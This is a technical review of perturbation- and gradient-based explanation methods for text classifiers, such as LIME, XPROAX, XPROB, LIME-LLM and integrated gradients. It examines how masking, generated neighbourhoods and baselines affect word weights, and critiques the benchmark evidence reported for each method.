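An example from Feng and colleagues supports the reply. A paragraph says where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model answers correctly, but it treats "Broncos" as the least important word and its confidence stays high when the word is deleted. The shortened question has no answer, because it no longer identifies the team. A low weight for "Broncos" would look wrong to a reader, but it would correctly show that the model barely uses the team's name. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the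 explanation method.

Users who want to know how deleting words affects a classifier need its output on the altered text, even if the classifier produces that output for a bad reason. For example, a spammer might remove "free" from a message, and the filter's operator may want to know whether the filter would still catch it. A developer may want to check whether a newsgroup classifier's output depends on the header word "Host". Output on incomplete text also matters for classifiers that receive fragments in normal use, such as search queries.

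Explanations that rely on deleting words can fail to show what the classifier learned from its training data, which Hase and colleagues argue is what people expect from an explanation. In their example, a developer trains BERT to classify single words as favourable or unfavourable, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Each explanation compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for the mask symbol alone, which never appeared in the training data. The output for the mask symbol depends largely on the network's random starting weights and on technical settings, so the explanation does too. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they don't give people the kind of information they expect.

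Deletion also doesn't show how the classifier would treat a natural review that lacked the same praise, since a reviewer who left out "superb" would have written a different sentence. Computing Shapley values, another way of scoring features, involves a related choice. A method can fill in missing features with values that fit the remaining ones, or it can ignore the remaining ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the better option depends on the application.

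### Removing whole sentences

Rychener and colleagues propose removing sentences instead of words. Besides causing a smaller shift, this leaves far fewer combinations to explore. A text with $n$ removable units has $2^n$ possible masks. Their Wikipedia passages average 137.7 words but only 5.1 sentences, and

$$2^{137.7} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{41}, \qquad 2^{5.1} \approx 34.$$

The GUTEK explainer removes as few sentences as possible, starting with copies of the text that lack just one. It then fits a linear regression without distance weights and uses the coefficients as sentence scores.

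They compared it with LIME on *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark by the same researchers. The classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer to a given question, and the correct explanation is the sentence with the answer. They calculated LIME's score for each sentence by adding up the weights of its words. The results below are the percentage of passages in which each method gave the correct sentence the highest score. RoBERTa was trained directly on this task, while ALBERT is a question-answering model adapted to it.

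| Method | Altered texts per passage | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.55 | 90.53 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.70 | 38.47 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.04 | 69.90 |
| Simple gradient method | none | 74.74 | 91.12 |
| Random choice | none | 24.64 | 25.38 |

GUTEK's large lead is weak evidence about the out-of-distribution problem. LIME uses 5,000 altered texts by default, and with only ten it has to estimate far more weights than it has observations. Its score rose by 20 to 31 points when it had 100 texts, so much of the gap comes from having too few samples. The gradient method also scores individual words, and it matched GUTEK on ALBERT without deleting anything.

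The benchmark also suits GUTEK particularly well, because GUTEK finds important sentences by removing text, and Rychener and colleagues checked the benchmark the same way. To confirm that the answer sentence is the right explanation, they showed that removing it lowers the model's output much more than removing everything else.

In an independent study, *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared sentences and tokens using SHAP, a relative of LIME that also fits a linear model to masks. When they explained the same prediction ten times, the top quarter of sentences varied less between runs than the top quarter of tokens, with all four transformers and on all three datasets.

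They also trained each model twice from different random starting weights and compared the two models' explanations. If broken sentences were the main reason that explanations depend on these weights, the explanations should agree more closely when whole sentences are removed instead of single tokens. They did for film reviews and medical abstracts, but for Wikipedia articles, removing tokens gave closer agreement for all four transformers.

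Zafar and colleagues then asked people to label texts with the model's important words or sentences highlighted:

| Highlighting | Film reviews, correct labels | Wikipedia articles, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Words | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

People did slightly better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words, but the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, they did best with no highlighting.

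Removing whole sentences instead of single words leaves more natural text but makes the explanation less detailed. The explanation can't show whether "not" or "bad" mattered in "This is not bad", and a one-sentence message has only one unit to remove.

### Training the classifier on masked text

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts so that they become normal inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with removed tokens by up to 22.9 points compared with ordinary training. The method of removing tokens also hardly mattered any more.

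Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a wider range of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Language models such as RoBERTa are already pretrained on text with mask symbols, but usually on only 12% to 15% of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning may undo that training. On 16 datasets, the new training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial tasks.

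LIME also draws the number of words to remove from a uniform distribution, so its copies should resemble the training texts of such a classifier if both use the same mask symbol.

This training also gives the outputs on fragments a definite meaning. If a classifier minimises the usual log loss on masked copies with their original labels, its best possible output for a mask $z$ is

$$f(z) = P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{the words that } z \text{ keeps}).$$

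For a fully masked text, this is the share of favourable reviews among training texts of that length. The outputs for "not" and the empty text in the first table would no longer be arbitrary, and they should be similar across the two classifiers.

Madsen and colleagues found that on fully masked texts, classifiers with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with masking did about as well as that. The researchers also ran a statistical test on the models' internal vectors to check whether masked texts were in-distribution. Masked texts consistently passed only in the models trained with masking, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. A text passes when the test detects no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

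Explanations that rely on masking were the most faithful of those the researchers compared, but LIME was not among them. The researchers did not measure whether the same methods do worse on ordinary classifiers, because they consider their deletion-based measure of faithfulness invalid for those classifiers.

The new meaning of the outputs can lead LIME to give weight to words that the classifier doesn't use in the complete text. For example, if reviews that mention a certain director are mostly favourable, the classifier learns to rely on the name when the other words are masked. LIME may then give the name a positive weight, even if it has no effect on the classifier's output for the complete review.

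Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. For example, a question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". Gupta and colleagues similarly trained models to recognise and reject meaningless text. Such training makes a classifier more cautious, but it doesn't necessarily make LIME's weights easier to interpret. If the classifier returns 0.5 for every ungrammatical fragment, a word can get a large weight just because deleting it makes the sentence ungrammatical.

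Any retraining produces a new classifier, so the explanations no longer describe the old one. Users of a commercial service usually can't retrain its model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) therefore corrects only the model's outputs. The paper calls the problem missingness bias and illustrates it with a brain scan that a model correctly labels as showing a tumour. When irrelevant parts of the scan are masked, the model labels it healthy, although the tumour is still visible.

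Their method, MCal, takes the vector $s$ of a classifier's raw scores for an altered input and replaces it with

$$Ws + b.$$

MCal chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected predictions match the classifier's predictions on the complete inputs as closely as possible. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. Sridhar and colleagues measured bias by how much masking changes the frequencies of the predicted classes. A score of 0 means no change, and a shift from an even split between two classes to 80/20 would score 0.19. MCal often did better than retraining the classifier on masked inputs. After retraining, the scores were 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions, compared with at most 0.03 on the images and tables they tested. They reported better LIME explanations only for the brain scans.

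For LIME on text, such a correction may change very little. If a two-class classifier produces a single score $s$, the correction turns it into $as + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are numbers. Fitting the LIME surrogate to the corrected scores then just multiplies every word weight by $a$. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of masked words, which can change the weights relative to one another. But texts with the same share of masked words still get the same correction, whichever words are missing.

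Fully masked texts, which can show whether a replacement token is neutral, also cause problems for other explanation methods. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a method that needs the classifier to give a roughly even output on a fully masked text. Some transformers, notably those that average the final vectors of all tokens, did not give this output and needed an extra processing step.

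## Does generated text give a better neighbourhood?

An alternative to retraining the classifier to handle fragments is to avoid producing them. A program writes complete new sentences that resemble the original, and the surrogate learns from the classifier's outputs on those. These sentences are usually more natural than fragments, but each word is then compared with the text that replaces it instead of with its absence, which can change its weight completely.

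Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) used two-word restaurant reviews to compare LIME with their own method, XPROAX, which generates its altered texts. In the table, a positive weight means the word supports the classifier's prediction.

| Review | Prediction | LIME | XPROAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| great food. | positive | great 0.70, food −0.24 | great 0.69, food 0.05 |
| horrible food. | negative | horrible 0.04, food −0.02 | horrible 0.45, food 0.02 |

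The classifier was almost certain about both reviews, yet LIME gave hardly any weight to "horrible". A likely reason is that the classifier also called the fragment "food." negative, so deleting "horrible" made almost no difference, whereas deleting "great" reversed the prediction. LIME's default settings produce exactly these weights if the classifier gives "food." a 94% probability of being negative and the full stop by itself 96%. Cai and colleagues suspected that short texts give LIME too few distinct copies to learn from, but this is less likely because a two-word text has only four possible masks and LIME covers them all.

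So LIME's 0.04 can be a correct measure of the effect of removing "horrible", while XPROAX measures the effect of replacing it with another word, such as "great".

### Sampling from an autoencoder

A text autoencoder converts a sentence into a vector and decodes vectors back into sentences. These vectors form its latent space. Changing a sentence's vector slightly and decoding the result should give a similar sentence.

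Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, used this to explain systems that output text, such as translation software. Their variational autoencoder assigns each sentence a bell-shaped cloud of vectors instead of a single point. They drew vectors from the cloud, widening it to get more distant variants, and ran the translation system on each decoded sentence. For each word $y_j$ of the original translation, they then fitted a logistic regression:

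$$P(y_j \text{ appears}) = \sigma\left(\theta_j \cdot \phi(\tilde{x})\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\phi(\tilde{x})$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which original words remain in the variant $\tilde{x}$. The method uses a Bayesian version of the regression, which gives a range for each coefficient. A final step divides the words into groups, with strong links within groups and weak links between them. The user sees these groups, each containing some input words and the output words that depend on them. A classifier has only one output to explain, so a single regression would be enough.

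Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the method on a known mapping by treating a pronouncing dictionary as the black box and trying to recover which letters produce which sounds. On 100 hand-labelled words, the method's error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of an alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. But they used real words with similar spellings as variants, so the test provides no evidence about the autoencoder.

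Because $\phi(\tilde{x})$ is a mask, the regression can't distinguish "great film" from "awful film" as variants of "good film".

XSPELLS, a method for short texts, also samples at random around a sentence's vector, but its surrogate is a decision tree that splits on the latent coordinates. Because users can't interpret these coordinates, they see example sentences instead of the tree. Some examples get the same label as the original and others get a different one, and the output lists the most frequent words in each group. For "i love this story", "love" had a frequency of 0.22 in the same-label group. "Story" was common in both groups, which suggests that it mattered little.

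XSPELLS's tree matched the classifier's label on every generated text in the comparisons by Cai and colleagues, though a deep enough tree can separate almost any set of examples. The generated sentences were often only loosely related to the original. For "the desserts were very bland", one contrasting example was "great hotel at this."

### Moving towards the decision boundary

XPROAX searches the latent space more deliberately. It starts with real texts that the classifier puts in the opposite class and picks the 25 whose vectors are closest to the original's. It draws two of these landmarks at random and takes evenly spaced points on the line between them. If a point decodes to a text in the opposite class, XPROAX draws a second line from that point to the original and decodes points along it. Somewhere on this second line the classifier's label changes. The closest text still in the opposite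 class becomes a landmark for the next round, so the search moves gradually towards the original. (The published formula for these lines has a reversed sign and, read literally, would move away from the second text.)

This works only if similar sentences have similar vectors and the decoder can reproduce the sentence it started from. Cai and colleagues argue that variational autoencoders often fail to reproduce the original sentence, in which case the generated texts are neighbours of some other sentence. They used a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore sentences from damaged copies.

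The surrogate is a linear regression on a bag of words, with a weight for every word that appears in the neighbourhood. This solves the problem with masks, because "great" and "awful" are now separate features. The user sees the weights of the words in the text, the most influential words outside it, and five generated examples from each class.

Words from outside the input text can reveal faults that deleting words would miss. A random forest classified "fries are n't worth coming back" as positive, and both LIME and XPROAX attributed the prediction mostly to "worth". XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which does not appear in the sentence. Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the prediction, so the forest had learned to handle "not" but missed the same negation written as "n't".

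*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* gives a stranger example from XPROAX's successor, XPROA. The explanation for "the desserts were very bland." included "sausage" and "rooms", neither of which is in that text. The classifier had labelled one of the generated texts, "the sausage were very good.", as negative. Each word appeared fewer than 20 times in the 20,000 training reviews, and "sausage" was more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. The classifier had apparently learned to treat "sausage" as a sign of a negative review. LIME could find this fault only by explaining a review that contained the word.

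### Editing real texts without a generator

An autoencoder is an opaque neural network, so these methods use one black box to explain another. The generator in these experiments needed 200,000 training texts, ten times as many as the classifier. The 2023 paper found that explanation quality depended heavily on the generator, and it proposed an alternative, XPROB, which edits real texts using word counts. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) developed XPROB further.

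XPROB starts with 80 real texts from the opposite class, chosen for their overlap with the original in TF-IDF terms. It then inserts words from the original into them one at a time. A word $w$ can go between two neighbouring words or replace a stretch of text, and XPROB chooses the place with the highest value of

$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{word before}) \times P(w \mid \text{word after})}{e^{\,j-i}},$$

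where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the words before and after the insertion. Both probabilities come from counts in a collection of 20,000 texts. If "very bland" and "bland." are common there, "bland" can replace "good" in "the desserts were very good." The denominator penalises edits that replace long stretches. XPROB repeats the process on the edited texts until it has about 400, and then fits the same kind of linear surrogate as XPROAX and shows the user the same kinds of information.

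XPROB looks at only one word on each side, which does not guarantee a grammatical sentence. Its output included "were the very bland: desserts" and "this story i", which are no more natural than LIME's fragments. A wider context would help, but Cai and colleagues point out that using the whole sentence would only reproduce texts already in the collection.

The table shows their results for a BERT classifier of Amazon reviews. They measured the drop in confidence after deleting words that the explanation marked as supporting the prediction and inserting words marked as opposing it.

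| Method | R-squared of surrogate | Drop in confidence | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| XSPELLS | – | 0.10 | 11.9 |
| XPROAX | 0.88 | 0.58 | 9.0 |
| XPROB | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

XPROAX and XPROB look much better than LIME, but neither measure gives a fair comparison. Their surrogates have a weight for every word in the neighbourhood, while LIME's has a weight only for each word in the review, and the reviews average about eight words. The extra weights make a good fit easier, and each method's R-squared is calculated on a different set of texts.

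The confidence test also favours methods that supply outside words. Inserting "ridiculous" into a favourable review lowers its score, but LIME can't suggest that word because it uses only words from the original text. The test also ignores words with weights of 0.1 or less in size, so an explanation with only small weights, like LIME's for "horrible food.", leads to no edits and no drop in confidence. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of outside words. In 2021 they tested a baseline that deleted up to three random words and inserted a strong word from the opposite class. On one restaurant-review classifier, it lowered confidence by only 0.14, compared with 0.56 for LIME and 0.83 for XPROAX. A strong word alone therefore isn't enough, but a test restricted to words in the original text would be a fairer comparison with LIME.

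Evidence on stability is mixed. The 2021 claim that XPROAX was more stable than LIME rested on a few hand-picked phrases. The later studies placed each of 200 adjective-noun pairs in five similar sentences, such as "very delicious soup" and "the soup is delicious". Within each set of five, the standard deviation of the adjective's weight averaged 0.109 for LIME, 0.148 for XPROAX and 0.082 for XPROB. On adjectives, XPROAX, which uses a neural generator, was the least stable of the three, and XPROB, which edits by fixed rules, was the most stable.

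### Free paraphrase by a language model

Large language models write far better sentences than these autoencoders. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate a neighbourhood with a wider vocabulary than the original text and examples from every class. They object that LIME's copies may all fall in the same class, which leaves the surrogate with little information about where the label changes. Like LIME, LLiMe fits a simple surrogate to the classifier's outputs. It gives the user a set of edits that would do most to change the prediction, along with an explanation produced using the language model.

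*LIME-LLM* argues that free paraphrase changes too much at once. Suppose a language model rewrites "The plot is dull." as "I loved the story!" and the probability of a negative review falls by 0.6. The fall could come from removing "dull", removing "plot", adding the new words or adding the exclamation mark. If "dull" and "plot" always disappear together, a linear surrogate fits equally well with a weight of 0.6 for "dull" and zero for "plot", the reverse, or 0.3 for each. With a ridge penalty, each word gets 0.3, even if the classifier ignores "plot".

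The main trade-off in choosing a neighbourhood is between keeping the text fluent and separating the effects of individual words. LIME's random deletions separate these effects well, because each word is missing from many copies that keep the others, but many of the copies are not fluent. Paraphrases are fluent but tend to change several words together, which makes it harder to tell which word affected the prediction.

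### Filling one gap at a time

LIME-LLM is meant to combine both benefits. It chooses a mask as LIME does, leaves the unmasked words unchanged, and uses a language model to fill the gaps. It generates one text per mask. As in LIME, the surrogate is a linear model on masks, so the user sees one weight per word.

For half of the texts, called "neutral", the language model must choose words that preserve the predicted label, and for the other half, called "boundary" texts, it must choose words that push the prediction towards another label. In boundary texts, the method preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The prompt forbids replacing these words with synonyms, because changing "terrible" to "poor", for example, might leave the label unchanged.

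These instructions help to determine the weights. If only word $j$ changes, and the language model fills its place with word $v$ with probability $p(v)$, the weight is

$$w_j = f(x) - \sum_v p(v)\, f(x_{j \to v}),$$

where $x_{j \to v}$ is the text with $v$ in place of word $j$. For a classifier that averages word vectors, this is the same weight as with a replacement token, except that the token's vector $h$ is now the average vector of the words the language model chooses, $\sum_v p(v)\, e_v$. In the toy classifier, "good film" has an output of 2.4, "great film" has 2.65 and "awful film" has −2.4:

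| What replaces "good" | Weight of "good" |
|---|---|
| Always "great" | −0.25 |
| "Great" and "awful" equally often | 2.28 |
| Always "awful" | 4.8 |

"Good" would count against a favourable review if all the replacements were neutral, and its weight would be twice the output for the whole text if they were all boundary replacements. Nothing in the classifier requires the even split, though it gives a sensible-looking weight.

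Whether replacement is the better comparison depends on the purpose. It suits a classifier that checks grammar, because trying a correct word in place of a wrong one is the natural way to find an error, while deleting a word often creates a new error. The spam filter's operator still needs deletion to learn the effect of removing "free". Deleting "not" from "This is not bad" also gives a natural sentence, "This is bad", which a method that always fills the gap would never test.

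Keeping the unmasked words fixed also doesn't fully remove the confounding. Suppose a classifier ignores sentiment and has learned only that reviews containing "movie" are usually favourable. For the review "dull film", the language model might produce two variants:

| Text | Words kept | Probability of a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| dull film | both | 0.9 |
| dull picture | dull | 0.9 |
| brilliant movie | neither | 0.1 |

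The linear surrogate fits all three texts exactly by giving "dull" a weight of 0.8 and "film" a weight of 0, although the classifier never uses "dull". This happens because the replacement for "film" depended on whether the text was generated to change the label. Masking the strongest sentiment words in the boundary texts makes this kind of error more likely, and it would favour words that people expect to matter.

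### How good is the evidence for LIME-LLM?

*LIME-LLM* tested the method on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three collections. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. HateXplain contains social media posts, and the test used only hateful and offensive ones. CoLA contains sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable, and the test used only unacceptable ones. The classifiers had labelled all 150 texts correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 altered versions of each text.

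The main score, ROC-AUC, compares the weights with words that people marked as reasons for the label. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random weights score 0.5 on average. The comparison included integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, and a version of SHAP.

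| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |

The paper reports gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%. But LIME scored well below chance on HateXplain and CoLA, which inflates the last two figures. Random weights would beat LIME by 49% on HateXplain and 96% on CoLA.

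The paper attributes LIME's low scores to broken text that provides no signal, but a method with no signal should score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means it distinguished the marked words from the others quite well but tended to rank them lower. Reversing the sign of every weight would raise its scores to 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both higher than LIME-LLM's.

LIME may have explained the wrong class, which would account for this pattern. By default, the LIME library explains the class numbered 1, whichever class the model predicted. In the standard numbering, class 1 is "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, and the test excluded both. A word that made a sentence unacceptable would then get a negative weight and rank near the bottom. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive", so the weights would have the wrong sign for the negative half of the texts, and LIME's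 score should be near 0.5, as it was (0.510). The paper reports default parameters for LIME, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Until someone repeats the comparison with weights for the predicted class, these figures can't show that LIME-LLM is better than LIME.

The reported kernel width is another sign of trouble with the baseline. The paper gives LIME's default as 0.75, which is part of the default for tabular data, whereas the text library uses 25. The researchers may only have reported the wrong number, but if they used 0.75 in the text library, a ten-word sentence missing one word would have had a weight of less than one ten-billionth in the fit.

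The comparison with integrated gradients doesn't depend on LIME's scores, but it isn't strong evidence either. LIME-LLM's lead on SST-2 is 0.016, from only 50 texts. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked words, LIME-LLM scored 0.425 on SST-2, below integrated gradients (0.483) and SHAP (0.455).

More importantly, agreement with marked words measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but the paper interprets LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients as a sign that it maps the classifier's decision boundary better. A language model can identify which words people consider offensive or favourable, and LIME-LLM uses that ability when it chooses and fills the gaps. Its weights could therefore match human judgement even if the classifier relied on something else, as in the "dull film" example. One way to check would be to train a classifier on a known irrelevant cue,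 such as "movie", and see whether LIME-LLM finds it.

The marked words may be biased towards a language model's judgement. An appendix describes people checking marks that a language model had drafted for SST-2 and CoLA, whereas the main text describes two people labelling the test sets independently. HateXplain's marks came from people, and LIME-LLM also led there, so drafting can't account for the whole result. The tests also covered only correct predictions, so they don't show how well the explanations work when the classifier is wrong, which is often when a developer needs them most.

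LLiMe's scores are also hard to interpret. It failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its score there is based on about seven explanations. It was also slow, taking 11 hours and 3,550 language-model calls for the 150 texts, while LIME-LLM took 58 minutes and 150 calls.

LIME-LLM also uses only 20 altered texts, so its regression has more weights than observations for any longer post. The data alone cannot determine those weights, so they depend partly on the regression's penalty.

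### Does a distance between embeddings help?

A generated text can differ from the original in meaning as well as in wording, so several of these methods measure distance with embeddings. XPROAX weights each text by its distance in the autoencoder's latent space. LIME-LLM averages two similarities:

$$\pi_x(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos_{\text{words}}(x,z) + \cos_{\text{embedding}}(x,z)\right].$$

The first compares bags of words and the second compares sentence embeddings. The embeddings come from a separate general-purpose model, so they don't show which changes matter to the classifier. *LIME-LLM* compared the mixture with each part on its own:

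| Similarity used | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| Embedding | 0.697 | 0.599 | 0.587 |
| Mixture | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.598 |

The mixture came first only on HateXplain, although the paper concludes that it works best. Embeddings did best on film reviews. Word overlap did best on grammar, where two sentences can have nearly the same meaning although only one is acceptable. Averaged over the three collections, the scores differ by less than 0.01.

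The choice of language model made a larger difference. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude, the score fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain, below integrated gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 and 0.659. The classifiers and the explained texts were the same each time, so the differences came from the language model that generated the neighbourhood.

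## Do gradient methods handle embeddings better?

Gradient methods measure how fast a classifier's output changes as a word's vector moves. They can do this because an embedding is continuous, whereas a word can only be present or absent. The simplest of these methods needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, compared with LIME's 5,000 queries, and involves no random sampling. However, it needs access to the network's internals, so it can't explain a web service that returns only probabilities.

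Gradient methods don't have to sample a neighbourhood of altered texts, but most of them still compare each word with a baseline. Integrated gradients, the best known of these methods, gives exactly the same weights as LIME for a classifier that averages word vectors.

### From a gradient to a word score

The gradient for token $t$ lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate of the token's vector $e_t$:

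$$\nabla_{e_t} f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,d}}\right).$$

For BERT, the gradient has 768 numbers per token, but a reader wants a single number for each token. Lopardo and colleagues describe four common ways to get it: take the mean, the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm), the length of the vector (the L2 norm), or the dot product of the gradient and the embedding (gradient times input).

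The toy classifier's gradient on "good film" is (1.5, 2) for both words. The table shows the four scores under the rotations that left the classifier's predictions unchanged.

| Clockwise rotation | Gradient | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product, "good" | Dot product, "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 2) | 1.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 53° | (2.5, 0) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
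| 90° | (2, −1.5) | 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

The mean and the L1 norm depend on the choice of axes, so they partly reflect which axes training happened to produce. Rotating the axes doesn't change the L2 norm or the dot product.

However, the gradient's L2 norm is the same for "good" and "film", because it measures how sensitive the output is to a change at each position, and an averaging classifier is equally sensitive at every position. The norm also has no sign. In the example sentence about attention-based explanations, the L1 and L2 norms both highlighted "questionable", but only gradient times input marked it as negative, as LIME did.

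Gradient times input does distinguish "good" from "film", because it estimates the effect of a replacement. If a token with vector $h$ replaces token $t$, the output falls by approximately

$$\nabla_{e_t} f(x) \cdot (e_t - h).$$

Setting $h$ to zero gives gradient times input, so this method, like MASE, compares every word with the arbitrary origin of the embedding space.

### Integrated gradients

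A gradient describes only very small changes, so it is misleading when the classifier is confident. The toy classifier gives "good film" a probability of 0.92, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. Gradient times input, computed on the probability, therefore gives "good" a score of only 0.18. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) calls this saturation.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with it. The method starts from a baseline text, with an uninformative vector $h$ at every position, and moves all the vectors in a straight line to those of the actual text. It averages the gradients along the way and takes the dot product with the distance each word has moved:

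$$\text{IG}_t = (e_t - h) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} f\big(b + a(x - b)\big)\, da.$$

Here $x$ is the vectors of the text, $b$ is those of the baseline text, and $a$ is the fraction of the distance covered. Software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen points or more. The scores of all the words add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero, "good" gets 0.42, the whole rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.92.

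If the averaging classifier outputs its score rather than a probability, its gradient for each word is $u/T$ at every point, so the integral is easy:

$$\text{IG}_j = \frac{u \cdot (e_j - h)}{T}.$$

This is LIME's weight when the replacement token has the vector $h$. The choice of baseline therefore has the same consequences as the choice of replacement token.

Researchers have used many baselines for text, including the zero vector, the unknown-word token, the mask symbol and the padding token, which fills unused positions. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) also lists the average of all the model's input embeddings.

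The test for a neutral replacement token also works for the baseline in integrated gradients. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, ran a model on texts made up entirely of one token. The output was 0.07, close to neutral, for 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. But a single mask token gave 1.36, so a baseline that is neutral for long reviews may not be neutral for short ones.

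### Gradients and LIME on an attention model

Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient of the same one-layer attention model for which they had worked out LIME's weights. For a single attention head, where token $t$ has attention share $\alpha_t$ and value $v_t$ and $W$ is the final layer, their result is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f(x) = \alpha_t W_v^\top W^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}} \big(W v_t - f(x)\big)\, W_k^\top q,$$

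where the matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn an embedding into its value and its key. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value. The second is the effect of changing its share of attention, which raises the score only if the token's own contribution, $W v_t$, is above the score of the whole text.

Taking the dot product with $e_t$ gives gradient times input:

$$\alpha_t W v_t + \alpha_t \big(W v_t - f(x)\big) \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}.$$

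The formulas for gradient times input and LIME both contain attention times value. LIME subtracts what the replacement token would contribute, while gradient times input adds the effect on attention. Both account for the final layer. The gradient formula is exact for this model, but LIME's is an approximation.

A short example shows how far the methods differ. Suppose "the", "good" and "film" have attention strengths of 3, 4 and 1, and values of 0, 2 and 0. The text scores $4 \times 2/8 = 1$. Integrated gradients and LIME both use the zero vector as their reference, which has an attention strength of 1 and a value of 0. LIME weights all eight masks equally.

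| Word | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.41 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| good | 1.69 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME all give "the" a negative score because it takes attention away from "good". Gradient times input exaggerates the effects of both words, and its scores add up to 1.28 instead of 1. Integrated gradients and LIME nearly agree when they use the same reference, although integrated gradients moves vectors continuously and LIME swaps whole words. Their scores could differ more in a deeper network.

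### Does the path need to pass near real words?

Integrated gradients runs the classifier on vectors between the baseline and the text, and these vectors don't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model was trained only on real word vectors. LIME faces a similar out-of-distribution objection.

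Their method, DIG, replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to the vocabulary. It starts from the word and searches the word's nearest neighbours for an anchor word. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word's value and the baseline's, and uses the adjusted point as the next stop. The next search starts from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the fewest coordinates to adjust.

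DIG's path depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the space until the word and the baseline differ in only one coordinate, only points on the straight line between them satisfy DIG's condition, and DIG becomes ordinary integrated gradients.

Sanyal and Ren tested discretized integrated gradients (DIG) on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using three collections of film reviews. They reported that DIG did better than integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. For DistilBERT on one collection, SST-2, the average distance from the path to the nearest word was 0.23 with DIG, compared with 0.34 with integrated gradients. People shown highlighted sentences also ranked DIG's explanations higher, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible to readers but not that they are faithful to the model.

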